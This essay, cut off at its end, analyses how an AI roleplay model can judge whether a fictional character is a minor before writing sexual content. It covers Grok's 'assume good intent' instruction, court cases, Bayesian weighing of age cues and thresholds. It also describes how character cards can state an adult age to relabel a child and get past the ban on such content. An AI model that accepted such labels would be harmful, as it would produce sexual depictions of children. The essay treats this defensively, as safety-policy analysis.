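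In *Safety Instructions*, an unofficial copy by the GitHub user pre63, the line is an example under a broader instruction to assume good intent and avoid worst-case assumptions "without evidence". The next example is that invoices made with AI are not necessarily fraudulent. The same document forbids help with child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", when a query clearly intends it. The dispute is therefore about how readily Grok should recognise that someone is a minor, since xAI did not tell Grok that such material was acceptable.

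Belanger wrote during a public outcry over sexualized images that Grok users had made of real people, some apparently children. She interviewed Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI products. He called the instruction to assume good intent "silly" and said that a requirement of "clear intent" means nothing in practice to a chatbot. He also argued that a well-meant request can produce a harmful result, because a model may associate ordinary phrases with younger-looking people. Georges has a commercial interest in stricter safeguards and acknowledged that he didn't know exactly how xAI's checks worked. The social network X declined to comment.

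His point about well-meant requests concerned pictures, but it also applies to text. Suppose a user writes "girl" and means a woman of 25. The model might associate the word with childhood and give her a school bag in its next reply. The story then contains a real cue that she is a minor, even though the user meant well. The instruction puts intent and age under one heading, but they are separate questions, because a user can mean no harm and still be writing about a fifteen-year-old.

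The line has since appeared in court filings. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing three victims in a class action against xAI, cites it as part of a deliberate design. Virginia's attorney general cited it in a lawsuit in November 2026, and Oregon filed a similar case the same day (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. The claims against the company are allegations, and both states' lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what the line did.

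It is unclear whether xAI has changed the wording. *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports that Grok became more restrictive about images in January 2026, but xAI could have done this without editing that line. In a safety framework dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) still described its most basic safeguard as training and instructing models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to engage in criminal activity. The published instructions may also differ from the ones in use. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog in July 2025 that xAI updated its public copy by hand, and that a passage the company blamed for an earlier incident had never appeared there.

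Even an accurate copy would be poor evidence of how Grok performs. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* gives the same warning about written instructions in general. To measure this line's effect, someone would have to run Grok on the same stories with and without the line and compare how it treats the characters.

The line is literally true. People of 18 and 19 are both teenagers and adults, and "girl" often refers to a grown woman. It also has a reasonable purpose, since a model that treated every "girl" as a child would refuse to write a love story about two 30-year-old women who call each other that.

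But "does not necessarily imply" is a very weak claim, and it is true of almost every cue, including homework and even a milk tooth. A model that disregarded every cue short of proof would have almost nothing from which to infer an age. A word can leave a character's age open and still make one answer more likely. "Teenage", for example, covers seven ages, five of them below 18. If writers used the word equally often for each age, about 71% of the characters it described would be minors. That figure is only an illustration, since we can't assume that writers use the word so evenly.

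The phrase "without evidence" has the same weakness, because "teenage" is itself evidence. A model could read the instruction as a reminder to check the rest of the story before deciding, which would be sensible, or as permission to treat the character as an adult until someone states a lower age. In many roleplays nobody states one, so under the second reading a character described only as "teenage" would be treated as an adult by default.

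A better instruction would say that "girl" can mean a grown woman, and that the model should consider who is speaking and what else the story shows about her. It would also say that "teenage" usually describes a minor, unless the story gives a reason to think otherwise. A first job at a bakery would not be enough, since 16-year-olds have those too.

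## How much each cue should count

A story might give one character a job at a bakery, a seat on the school bus, a father who calls her "kiddo" and a stated age of 19. A model has to make a single judgement of her age from these cues. It can rank the kinds of cue and follow the highest-ranked one in the story, or it can give every cue a weight and combine them. Ranking is simpler, and researchers have used it to label several hundred characters. Weighting works better when cues conflict, but it needs figures that are hard to get for fiction.

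### A fixed order of cues

The dataset *S-VoCAL*, from March 2026, lists traits that affect how a character's voice should sound, for 952 characters in 192 novels. Most of the traits came from Wikidata, a public database, but it had ages for only 40 of the characters, so annotators labelled another 319 by hand. They sorted characters into children (0 to 12), teenagers (13 to 17), adults (18 to 59) and seniors (60 and over). Because the adult group starts at 18, the results are more useful here than those of studies that group 17- and 19-year-olds together.

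The annotators looked for four kinds of evidence in a fixed order and used the first kind they found:

1. an age stated as a number
2. an age relative to someone else's, such as "younger than his 18-year-old sister"
3. a descriptive word, such as "boy", "teenage girl" or "old man"
4. behaviour, role or situation in life, with high school indicating a teenager, and marriage or a stable job indicating an adult

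If none of these led to a reasonable conclusion, they left the age blank.

The annotators treated a non-human character's stated age as a human age if it was realistic, so an elf of 20 counted as a 20-year-old human would. When the stated age was unrealistic, as with a 200-year-old vampire, they ignored the number and judged the character by behaviour and appearance. Under this rule, a 200-year-old vampire who looks 15 and attends tenth grade would be a teenager. The guidelines let weaker evidence override a stated age only when no human could be that old, so the same vampire would be an adult if his card gave his age as 24.

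Two annotators independently labelled 293 of the characters. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, and kappa rose to 0.74 when near misses earned partial credit. The F1 score for agreement was 0.90 for adults, 0.78 for children, 0.71 for seniors and 0.44 for teenagers. The annotators therefore matched each other on fewer than half of their "teenager" labels, but that score is based on ten characters, so one or two different decisions would have changed it a lot. They also worked from plot summaries and character analyses on study websites rather than from the novels, and a summary can easily leave out the detail that separates a girl of 17 from a woman of 20.

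Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 14B, then estimated the ages from passages in the novels. Their weighted F1 scores, which weight each of the four categories by its number of characters, were 0.78 and 0.80. A program that always answered "adult" would have scored 0.66, because most of the characters are adults. With partial credit, the models scored 0.93 and 0.94, but the always-"adult" program scored 0.91 without recognising any minors. Its score is that high because calling a teenager an adult, the error that matters most in roleplay, still gets 0.8 of a point.

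The scores may also overstate how well the models would do on a new story. All the novels date from before 1940 and many are classics, so the models have probably memorised parts of them. But both models are small, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

A more basic limit is that the ranking shows which cue to prefer but not by how much. It can't settle a conflict between two cues of the same rank, as when a character has a steady job and attends high school. A higher-ranked cue also always overrides lower-ranked ones, even if it is weak and many of them contradict it.

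### Odds and likelihood ratios

Weighing a cue starts with counting how many minors and how many adults show it. In an example where all the figures are invented, 1,000 of 20,000 characters are minors (5%) and 19,000 are adults. One of them, Marek, plays the drums in a band and leaves a rehearsal early to finish his homework. If writers mention homework for 30% of minors and 5% of adults, it appears with 300 minors and 950 adults. A character with homework is therefore a minor in 300 of 1,250 cases, or 24%.

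Now suppose Marek's card states an adult age. If writers give an adult age to 5% of the minors with homework and 50% of the adults with homework, 15 minors and 475 adults remain. The probability that Marek is a minor falls to 15 in 490, about 3%.

A formula called the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result without the imaginary crowd:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

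The odds are the number of minors for each adult, which starts at 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how often the cue appears with minors divided by how often it appears with adults. It is 6 for the homework (30% divided by 5%) and 1/10 for the stated adult age (5% divided by 50%). Multiplying 1/19 by 6 and then by 1/10 gives odds of about 0.032, which is again a probability of 3%. A cue with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence that the character is an adult.

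A minority of legal scholars assess trial evidence in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). The entry describes a common mistake that the formula exposes. Suppose an expert testifies that an innocent person would have a 5% chance of matching the blood at a crime scene. Jurors may conclude that a defendant who matches is 95% likely to be the source. But if the other evidence made him only 1% likely to be the source, the match raises that to about 17%. Similarly, the fact that homework is six times as common among minors in the example does not make Marek six times as likely to be a minor.

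Forensic dentistry has figures for how much a single cue should count. *Diagnostic performance of Demirjian's third molar maturation stages G, G1, and H* starts from a 41.4% probability that a male in its sample is 18 or over. A wisdom tooth that has reached a certain late stage raises this to 76.3%, and one that has not reached it lowers the probability to 2.9%. The mature tooth therefore multiplies the odds of adulthood by about 4.6, while the immature tooth divides them by about 24. The same examination can thus give modest or strong evidence, depending on the result. Details in a story can behave similarly, since a ten-year-old's bedtime is strong evidence of a character's age, while having no bedtime is only weak evidence.

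### The starting probability

Marek's 3% depends heavily on the 5% at the start, which is called the prior. The same two cues lead to very different results in other kinds of story, as these invented figures show:

| Probability of a minor before any cue | With the homework only | With the stated adult age only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (say, an office drama) | 6% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 24% | 0.5% | 3% |
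| 40% (say, a story set in a small town's school) | 80% | 6% | 29% |

A model needs a prior over characters' ages to estimate how likely it is that a particular character is an adult. Mostad, Schmeling and Tamsen (2021), in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*, argue that the probability that someone is over 18 is meaningless without an assumption about the ages of the people being assessed. They suggest that caseworkers choose from a short list of priors according to the circumstances of the case. For roleplay, the list might have a prior for each genre and setting.

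A badly chosen prior can be corrected if enough cases follow. In a simulation, Mostad and colleagues started by assuming that 90% of a group were adults, when the average age was 17.5. For the most mature combination of knee and tooth, this prior put the odds of adulthood at 4.31 instead of 0.86. After 1,000 simulated cases, a prior learned from the results brought the odds to 0.73. But the method depends on data about how knees and teeth develop in people of known age. To copy it, a service would first need many stories in which careful readers had agreed on the characters' ages.

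The likelihood ratio of a cue isn't fixed either, because it depends on which minors and adults the model is comparing. If the adults in a story are mostly parents and shopkeepers, homework points fairly clearly to a minor. In a story set at a university, nearly every adult has homework, so the ratio may be close to 1. Mostad and colleagues found the same effect in their data. They compared three priors that all made 70% of the group adults but spread the ages differently. For one combination of knee and tooth, the resulting odds of adulthood were 0.87, 1.03 and 1.44, so the person was more likely to be a minor under one prior and an adult under the other two.

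Judging a character's age from the prior alone may seem unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an imaginary rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against that person on this basis. A user might similarly object if a model treated a character as a pupil only because the story takes place near a school. The objection is weaker here because nobody is being sued and the user can usually clarify the character's age with a sentence or two about her life. It is still a good reason to look for cues about the character herself before relying on the setting.

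### Cues that come from the same fact

Suppose Marek also mentions a strict teacher and changes out of a school uniform before rehearsal, and that each of the three cues has a ratio of 6 on its own. Multiplying the ratios gives 216, which would raise a prior of 5% to 92%. That is too high because the cues overlap, as "short" and "slight" do. Most of the overlap comes from the fact that Marek attends classes.

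Multiplication is correct only if the cues are independent among minors and also among adults. Having homework and having a teacher are not independent among adults, since adults who have homework are plainly more likely to have a teacher. A correlation across all characters isn't a problem in itself, because any two good age cues will be correlated when minors and adults are counted together.

The correct method is to estimate how much more common each new cue is among minors than among adults, given the earlier cues. A teacher is perhaps 1.2 times as common among minors with homework as among adults with homework, so that cue adds very little. A uniform is perhaps three times as common among minors with homework and a teacher as among adults with both, since few evening classes require one. The combined ratio is then 6 × 1.2 × 3, or 21.6, and the probability is 53%. These figures are also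 invented, but the uniform would keep much of its value in any realistic version because it helps to rule out the evening school.

A well-known trial shows the error of treating related cues as independent. In 1964, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Janet and Malcolm Collins with a robbery because they matched witnesses' descriptions of the robbers. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of six features, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, pointing out that the features were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches. It also found that nobody had obtained the individual frequencies by a reliable method. The same objection would apply to a model that made up a likelihood ratio for every detail in a story.

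Some cues overlap less. Mostad and colleagues estimated a correlation of only 0.1 between knee and wisdom tooth development among males of the same age, and could not rule out zero. A character's breaking voice and his being in ninth grade are similarly separate cues to his age.

When cues do overlap, their total value levels off quickly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, then *k* estimates are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, three estimates are worth about 1.4 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.6, and the total never exceeds 1.7. Details in a story aren't numerical estimates, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but their total value should level off in a similar way.

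Shao and colleagues also tested how four current commercial models handle overlapping evidence. Each of their 2,976 puzzles had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each issued three reports. The prompt explained how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other. Telling the model to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting, had mixed effects. When the errors in the reports were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which moved their answers further from the correct probability because it meant discarding useful reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse in those puzzles, but it improved when the reports merely repeated their source. GPT-6 Luna usually failed to follow the instruction, but the instruction still improved its answers slightly.

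A service that told its model to count everything about school as one cue might therefore solve one problem but make the model ignore the uniform. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses language models to estimate likelihoods for forecasts, takes an approach closer to the correct method. The model can judge each new piece of evidence in light of the earlier ones. It gets a summary of the earlier evidence without the running probability, so that its current estimate doesn't influence how it interprets the next item. Otherwise, a model that already rated Marek as likely to be a schoolboy could interpret everything he did as a sign of it.

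### The threshold for acting

A probability doesn't settle what the model should do. Let *p* be the probability that the character is a minor, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the character as an adult has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, since it is a mistake only if the character is a minor. Treating the character as a minor has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The two are equal when

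***p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)**

and above that value it is better to treat the character as a minor. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Both numbers are invented for the example and do not describe any real system.

With this 1% threshold, a model should treat Marek as a minor, because the probability that he is one is 3%, even though he is probably an adult. Anyone who accepts the 99-to-1 ratio accepts that about 97 out of 100 such decisions would be false alarms. Someone who thought a miss was only nine times as bad as a false alarm would set the threshold at 10% and treat him as an adult. At the 1% threshold, the homework changes the decision, because his stated adult age alone would have lowered the probability to 0.5%.

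The threshold applies only to content that would be wrong if the character were a minor. In any other scene, *M* is zero, so the formula gives a threshold of 100%.

Criminal courts use the same reasoning but reach the opposite result, a high threshold for acting, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is nine times as bad, a court should convict only when guilt is more than 90% likely. Legal scholars still argue about whether to derive standards of proof from how bad each error is. Günther (2026) defends the idea in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, proposing that judges minimise the expected harm from injustice.

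A very low threshold is harmful when the available evidence is weak. Mostad and colleagues considered the case where wrongly classing a child as an adult is ten times as bad as the reverse, which corresponds to a threshold of about 9%. They calculated the odds of adulthood for males, using 12 priors and nine likely combinations of knee and tooth findings. The highest odds were 7.32, below the required 10, so everyone assessed would have been classed as a child and the examinations would have made no difference. In Marek's case, the 5% prior is already above the 1% threshold, so a model using these numbers would treat every character as a minor until something in the story suggested otherwise.

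Fiction can supply much stronger evidence of adulthood than an X-ray can, which makes a low threshold more practical. Suppose Marek has an ex-wife and has worked at a shipyard for ten years, and that such details are 100 times as common among adults as among minors. His probability of being a minor drops from 3% to 0.03%, and the model can disregard the homework.

The threshold also has to account for the number of characters in the scene. If five characters each have a 0.8% chance of being a minor, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is a minor is nearly 4%. When the same content involves all five, the model should compare the combined chance with the threshold.

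Keeping the estimate and the threshold separate is usually better. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on classifiers built by some standard methods, so training on a larger share of stories about minors may not make a classifier more cautious. Separate steps also let a company change its view of how serious each kind of mistake is without retraining the classifier, and let a reviewer see whether a bad decision came from misreading the story or from a badly chosen threshold.

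### Whether a firm rule allows any weighing

If Marek is a minor, the ban on sexual content about minors applies in full, whatever the user wants and however good the story is. Many people will object that weighing probabilities and consequences lets a model trade this ban away. But the only uncertainty is whether Marek is a minor, which is a question of fact that no rule can determine.

Refusing to weigh the evidence would not make the ban any firmer. If the model applied it whenever there was the slightest chance that a character was under 18, the ban would cover every character, even a grandmother, because nothing in an unfinished story is completely certain. Requiring certainty that a character was a minor would mean the ban hardly ever applied. Any workable policy therefore has a threshold between these extremes, even if its designers never write it down. An instruction such as "when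 in doubt, treat the character as a minor" has one too, because the model must still decide how much doubt is enough.

The objection is right about what *F* and *M* may include. *F* stands only for the harm of a false alarm and must not include any benefit from content about someone who really is a minor, since the rule gives that no value. The model also should not lower *M* because a character is close to 18. Mostad and colleagues try a version in which mistakes about a person of 17.9 count for less than mistakes about one of 16. This may be sensible for some legal decisions, but the developers' rules make no such allowance.

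Weighing the cues means accepting some misses, which is uncomfortable to admit. A fixed ranking that puts stated ages first also produces misses, but without anyone having decided how many are tolerable.

### Comparing explanations instead of adding up cues

Critics of using probability in court often say that jurors don't reason this way. The psychologists Pennington and Hastie proposed a "story model", summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which jurors construct accounts of what happened and choose the one that is most coherent, is most complete and best fits the evidence. A language model could do the same with Marek, comparing an account in which he is a schoolboy whose card is wrong with one in which he is a man of 24 who takes evening classes.

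Comparing explanations has an advantage over multiplying ratios, because each explanation covers both the homework and the teacher, so the two cues are less likely to be counted twice. It also shows which further detail would help most. A uniform would fit a schoolboy much better, and a shift at the shipyard would fit a man taking evening classes. But choosing the better explanation ignores how probable the other one is. If evening classes are the better explanation, Marek is judged an adult whether the chance that he is a schoolboy is 0.1% or 30%. The model should act differently in those two cases, because one mistake would do much more harm than the other. So it makes sense to use explanations to group the cues, and then to estimate how probable the less likely explanation remains.

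How reliably language models do the second step depends on the method they use. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in a conversation, but that reasoning and the ability to run code improve them drastically. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) had earlier found that larger and more capable models update more consistently. In one of their two settings, an invented world of proteins, Filbry and colleagues set the probabilities themselves. A story doesn't supply these probabilities, and a model that multiplies perfectly will still go wrong if it starts from a bad guess about how many adults have homework. The exam-answer study described earlier also gives a reason not to take a stated "3%" literally, since most models' confidence in that study was no guide to their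 accuracy.

Exact ratios would imply more precision than the evidence supports, so the table uses rough categories. It gives one possible scale for cues that belong to the present scene, based on a judgement of the evidence about schools, bodies, speech and family words rather than on measurements.

| Cue | Rough weight | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing milk teeth; being in tenth grade | Very strong evidence of a minor | An explicit explanation, such as an adult returning to school |
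| Needing a parent's signature for a school trip | Strong evidence of a minor | A school that asks this of 18-year-olds too |
| Being in twelfth grade; being called "teenage" by the narrator | Leaves serious doubt | A birthday, or the month of the school year |
| Having homework | Modest evidence of a minor | A university or evening class |
| Being short or baby-faced; being called "kiddo" by a parent | Almost none | Signs that the character is still growing |
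| Speaking formally; having a first job | Almost none | Facts that require years of adult life |
| Having signed a lease; being in the first year of college | Strong evidence of an adult | A hint that the character is unusually young for it |
| Having a grown-up son or a pension from work | Very strong evidence of an adult | A joke, a game of pretend or a costume |

A model can use such a scale without doing arithmetic. Several cues from one row count for little more than one if the same fact explains them all, and a very strong cue should outweigh any number of modest ones that point the other way. The table has no row for a stated age. In a published novel, a stated age would belong near the top or bottom of the table, but in a roleplay its weight depends on who stated it and why.

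## When a stated adult age conflicts with the other cues

A novelist who writes that a character is 34 usually has nothing to gain by getting it wrong. The author of a character card may know that the number affects what the model will write. These three entries are invented:

Hana Weiss, 30, is a surgeon. She is five feet tall with a round face, and visitors to the ward mistake her for a child. Callie is 18, but she is in sixth grade and her dad packs her lunch. Wick is a 400-year-old forest spirit who is afraid of the dark and still learning to tie his shoes.

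Each card states an adult age but also contains something that suggests a child. Most readers will take Hana for a woman, and Callie and Wick for children. A model could try to reach the same answers by relying on the stated age, by going with the overall impression, or by treating the stated age as evidence whose weight depends on how it was given.

### Three rules

The best argument for letting the stated age decide is that writers invent their characters. Hana's only age is the one on her card, so a reader who insists that she is really 14 has misread it. The rule gives the right answer for most cards. It is also predictable, because users know in advance how the model will treat a character, and the result doesn't depend on the character's height or face.

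Callie's stated age gives the wrong answer. She is in sixth grade, where students are usually 11 or 12, and nothing else on her card suggests she is older. If models relied on the stated age alone, an author could make any fictional child count as an adult by changing the number, and the ban on sexual content about minors would apply only when authors chose to label their characters as minors.

A stated age under 18 deserves more trust than a stated adult age, since people seldom have a reason to label an adult character as a minor. If a character card says that a company's head of accounts is 16, the age may be a typo, but the model should treat her as 16 until someone explains the mismatch.

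The overall impression is harder to manipulate with a label. After forty pages about a child, a reader still pictures a child, even if the first page states an adult age. Judging by overall impression gives the right answer for Callie and Wick. For Hana, the answer depends on whether the reader pays more attention to her job or her height. Impressions also vary with readers' prejudices about race and disability, and an eloquent 16-year-old in a suit may come across as an adult.

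A model that weighs the stated age treats it as testimony, much as historians treat the date on a letter. They trust the date more if the writer knew it and had no reason to falsify it. Hana's stated age fits a job that takes years of training, so the model can accept it. Callie's fits nothing else about her, which gives the model reason to doubt it. The drawback is that a model may believe "18" in one story and doubt it in another, which can look arbitrary to the user. Weighing the stated age also doesn't settle Wick's case, because nobody doubts that he is 400.

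### What gives a stated age its weight

A stated adult age can be strong evidence that a character is an adult, or no evidence at all, because its likelihood ratio depends on the situation in which someone gives it. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the other cues have already made it 90% likely that the character is a minor.

| How the adult age was given | Minors who would get it | Adults who would get it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a minor afterwards |
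|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a card whose author had no rule in mind | 2% | 40% | 1/20 | 31% |
| In a card form that accepts only adult ages | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 89% |
| In an operator's statement that all characters are adults | 100% | 100% | 1 | 90% |
| By the user, after the model objected | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 87% |

An operator's blanket statement, like the one in Robin's detective story, applies equally to every character, so it can't help distinguish a minor from an adult. It may still change the starting probability if the operator actually removes stories about children. Even with the most credible label in the table, there is a 31% chance that the character is a minor, which is far too high for content that would be wrong if she were one.

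The timing of a stated age matters because an objection gives the user a new reason to say that a character is an adult. An age given before any objection is probably just part of the description. After an objection, someone who has been writing about a child and someone who has been writing about a graduate student may both reply "she's 20". A late answer should still count for something, since few people think to state an age until the question comes up. It should count for more if it explains the cue that caused the doubt, which a bare number doesn't do. For example, "She's 26, and the homework is for police college" gives a new reading of the homework, which the model can check against earlier scenes.

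Replacing a character's stated age is different from supplying one that was missing. If a card said 15 yesterday and says 18 today, but the character still has the same teacher and bedtime, the author has only changed the age label on the same character.

An early statement can be unreliable too, because a card's writer may have anticipated the objection. The model also has to check whether the story supports the stated age. One way is to replace that age with the one the other cues suggest and see what else would have to change. Hana could not operate on patients, supervise junior doctors or have an old friend from medical school if she were 12. Callie's card would need no other correction, because her stated age has no connection with the rest of her life.

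By the same comparison, a career and a grown-up past are stronger evidence of adulthood than a stated age, because they limit what the writer can do next and typing "18" does not. A surgeon who has a patient at 7 a.m. can't also have a spelling test at 9 a.m. If such facts are 100 times as common among adults as among minors, as in the earlier shipyard example, they would lower the 31% in the table to about 0.4%. They deserve this weight only if the story uses them. A job title that appears once, just after an objection, is almost as weak a piece of evidence as a stated age.

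Repeating a character's stated age adds very little. An author who writes three times on a card that a character is over 18 has still made only one claim. The repetition also suggests that the author expected someone to doubt it, because readers can usually tell that a character is an adult without being told. This isn't proof of bad faith, since some services tell every author to include such a line.

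### The legal tests

Some laws on sexual material about children cover fictional characters whose age is disputed. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess certain images of children, including drawings of imaginary ones. An image counts if the "predominant impression" is that the person shown is a child, even if some of the physical characteristics are not a child's. Because the test is the impression the image gives, a caption stating an adult age would not settle the matter. The provision covers only images, so it doesn't apply to text roleplay, but it is a clear example of a legislature making overall impression the test.

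Australia's federal Criminal Code also covers written material. It uses the phrase "is, or appears to be" under 18 for material that depicts a person, and "is, or is implied to be" for material that describes one. The second phrase suits prose better because readers can't see how old a character looks. Neither phrase gives special authority to a stated age.

The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which give no method for establishing a character's age, don't address this conflict either.

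### The New South Wales ruling

In February 2026, a Sydney court ruled on an erotic novel by Lauren Mastrosa that repeatedly stated that its main character was 18 but gave her the speech, behaviour and belongings of a small child. The magistrate, Bree Chisholm, read the whole book and found that it implied the character was a child, according to 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026). She found Mastrosa guilty of possessing, disseminating and producing child abuse material.

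The defence had relied on the stated age. At an earlier hearing, described in Bolza's *Lauren Ashley Mastrosa*, the barrister Margaret Cunneen argued that the character was 18 throughout and that her childlike speech was lawful role play between consenting adults. A police officer who had read the novel disagreed that she was always 18, because in an early section the male character remembers her as a three-year-old. But he conceded that she was 18 in all the sexual scenes. The defence still lost, so the stated age in those scenes did not decide the case.

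Chisholm rejected the argument that the book did not imply a child. The Independent's *‘Offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse material, judge rules* quotes her as saying it was important that the childlike descriptions and language occurred in the sexual passages themselves. 1News adds that she noted how often the language was repeated. She also concluded that a reasonable reader would find the book offensive, which is a separate part of the offence unrelated to age.

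The ruling does not seem to depend on disbelieving the character's stated age. The court could accept that the character was an adult role-playing as a child and still find that the text described a child to its readers. If that reading is right, a court can consider what a passage portrays as well as how old the character is. The reading is tentative because press reports quote only parts of the judgment.

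On 28 April 2026, Chisholm recorded a conviction and imposed an 18-month community corrections order, which is served outside prison. Bolza reports in *Author Lauren Ashley Mastrosa, who wrote under pen name Tori Woods* that Mastrosa was also placed on the Child Protection Register for eight years, and that the maximum penalty was ten years in prison. When explaining why a conviction was unavoidable, Chisholm referred to "such a young child", which gave the stated age of 18 no weight.

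Mastrosa appealed against both the conviction and the sentence. The appeal was due before Parramatta District Court in June 2026, according to 1News' *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported an outcome by early December, so the original ruling is a weak guide to how higher courts would decide.

The case is more useful as a guide to caution. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a model can decline to write a scene on much weaker evidence because refusing punishes nobody. So if a stated adult age did not prevent a conviction, it is a poor reason for a model to write similar material. This would still be true if the conviction were overturned on appeal, because a service may refuse material that is legal.

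The case also shows the risk of judging a text from excerpts, which will sometimes give the wrong impression. Excerpts had circulated online before the arrest, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Bolza reports that the person who complained had not read the entire book, and that the police had not read it when they arrested Mastrosa. Chisholm read the whole book before reaching her finding, but a classifier that receives only the latest turn of a roleplay has to judge from an excerpt.

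### Ancient characters written as children

A passage's portrayal of a character matters most with characters like Wick, whose stated age is true but doesn't show how much they have matured. In the television series *The Mandalorian*, Grogu is 50 years old but behaves like a toddler because his species grows slowly. J. M. Barrie's Peter Pan never grows up, so the number of years he has lived is little guide to his maturity.

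In *S-VoCAL*, annotators ignored unrealistic ages for this reason and judged by behaviour and appearance. By that method, Wick is a child of about five. The weighing rule can reach the same result if the model considers whether "400" is evidence of maturity. A high age is strong evidence that a human has grown up, but it is no evidence for forest spirits, who may take a thousand years to do so. An author can also make a spirit 400 or 4,000 without changing a line of dialogue.

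Great age doesn't make a character a child either. If Wick's sister is also 400, presides over the forest's court, and has raised two children, she is an adult even if she is small and has no wrinkles. An android whose maker switched her on last spring and who now practises law presents the opposite problem. Her stated age of one is accurate, but it would be absurd to treat her as a baby if she has an adult's body, mind and position. She is an exception to the advice to trust stated ages under 18, but would no longer be one if the story showed her learning to talk.

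The most difficult ancient characters have a child's body and an adult's mind. In Anne Rice's *Interview with the Vampire*, Claudia becomes a vampire when she is about five, then lives for decades and comes to hate the body she is trapped in. An author could fairly object that she has an adult's memories and judgement, and that calling her a child repeats the injustice the book is about. But a sexual scene with her would still describe a child's body, so a model should apply the ban on sexual content about minors. It can still write her anger, her intelligence and her quarrels with the adults who made her, which Rice's story mainly depends on.

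### Objections from authors

Authors decide the facts within a story, including a character's age, and this is a good reason to believe Hana's card. But stating an age doesn't determine what the text portrays. If a writer says a character is tall but has her walk under tables, the writer has described a short character.

Mastrosa's barrister made a narrower objection, AAP reported, telling the court that the law does not stop people writing about adults who play such roles. Many adults in fiction pretend to be younger. An actress of 35 may play a boy in a pantomime, and a detective of 26 may enrol at a high school to catch a thief. The adult usually stays visible in these stories. The actress takes off her cap and complains about her knees, and the detective reports to her sergeant after school. If the story dropped these details and described only a boy or a pupil for page after page, readers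 would gradually lose sight of the adult. An explanation such as "she's undercover" is also weak evidence of adulthood if it never affects the plot. Before writing any content that depends on age, a model should check that the adult is still present in the scene and that the scene isn't presenting her as a child.

Cunneen also argued at sentencing that her client had made a mistake and never planned to write child abuse material. Chisholm accepted that Mastrosa had seemed shocked at her arrest and had co-operated with the police, but convicted her anyway. A model doesn't have to determine what an author intended, because a passage can portray a child whether or not its author meant it to. It also doesn't need to accuse anyone when it asks a question or refuses.

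Others object that fictional characters can't be harmed, so their ages shouldn't matter. The criminologist Larissa Christensen replies that virtual abuse material can hide images of real abuse, serve as a grooming tool and lead some people towards offending. Her first point applies to images much more than to text. The objection is to the ban itself, and a model that follows the ban still has to judge which characters it covers.

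Authors have a stronger complaint about predictability. The police officer in the New South Wales case said that officers receive no formal training in classifying such material, and The Conversation's *A Sydney ‘dark romance’ author is charged with producing child sex abuse* (2025) notes that the legislation has no literary merit defence. A novelist who can't tell in advance how a court or a model will read a character may avoid legitimate subjects. Letting the stated age decide would remove this uncertainty, but it would also mean accepting Callie as an adult. It would be better for a service to reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of cues that outweigh a stated age and cues that don't.

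### Objections from adults with youthful traits

A small build doesn't conflict with a stated adult age. If Hana's card says she is 30, that is enough, even if she is short and the card gives no job. A woman who is five feet tall could reasonably object if a model needed Hana to have a career before accepting her age, since nobody asks that of a tall character. A model should look for further support only when a cue fits very few adults, such as being in sixth grade or having milk teeth.

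Judging a character's age by looking for an "adult life" can also be unfair. Careers, leases and marriages are easy to recognise, but many adults have none of them. A man of 38 with a learning disability may live with his parents, have no paid job and spend his evenings watching cartoons. He still has things that take years to acquire, such as an old friend from the day centre or a nephew he remembers as a baby. Even without these, his stated age stands, because living at home and liking cartoons are too common among adults to contradict it.

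This protects most, but not all, adults with youthful traits. Some adults enjoy toys, wear children's clothes because they fit, and speak in a high voice, and an author may want to write about one of them falling in love. Each trait has an innocent explanation, but a story that dwells on all of them and little else may end up portraying a child, and careful readers could disagree about where that happens.

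### Conflicts that remain hard

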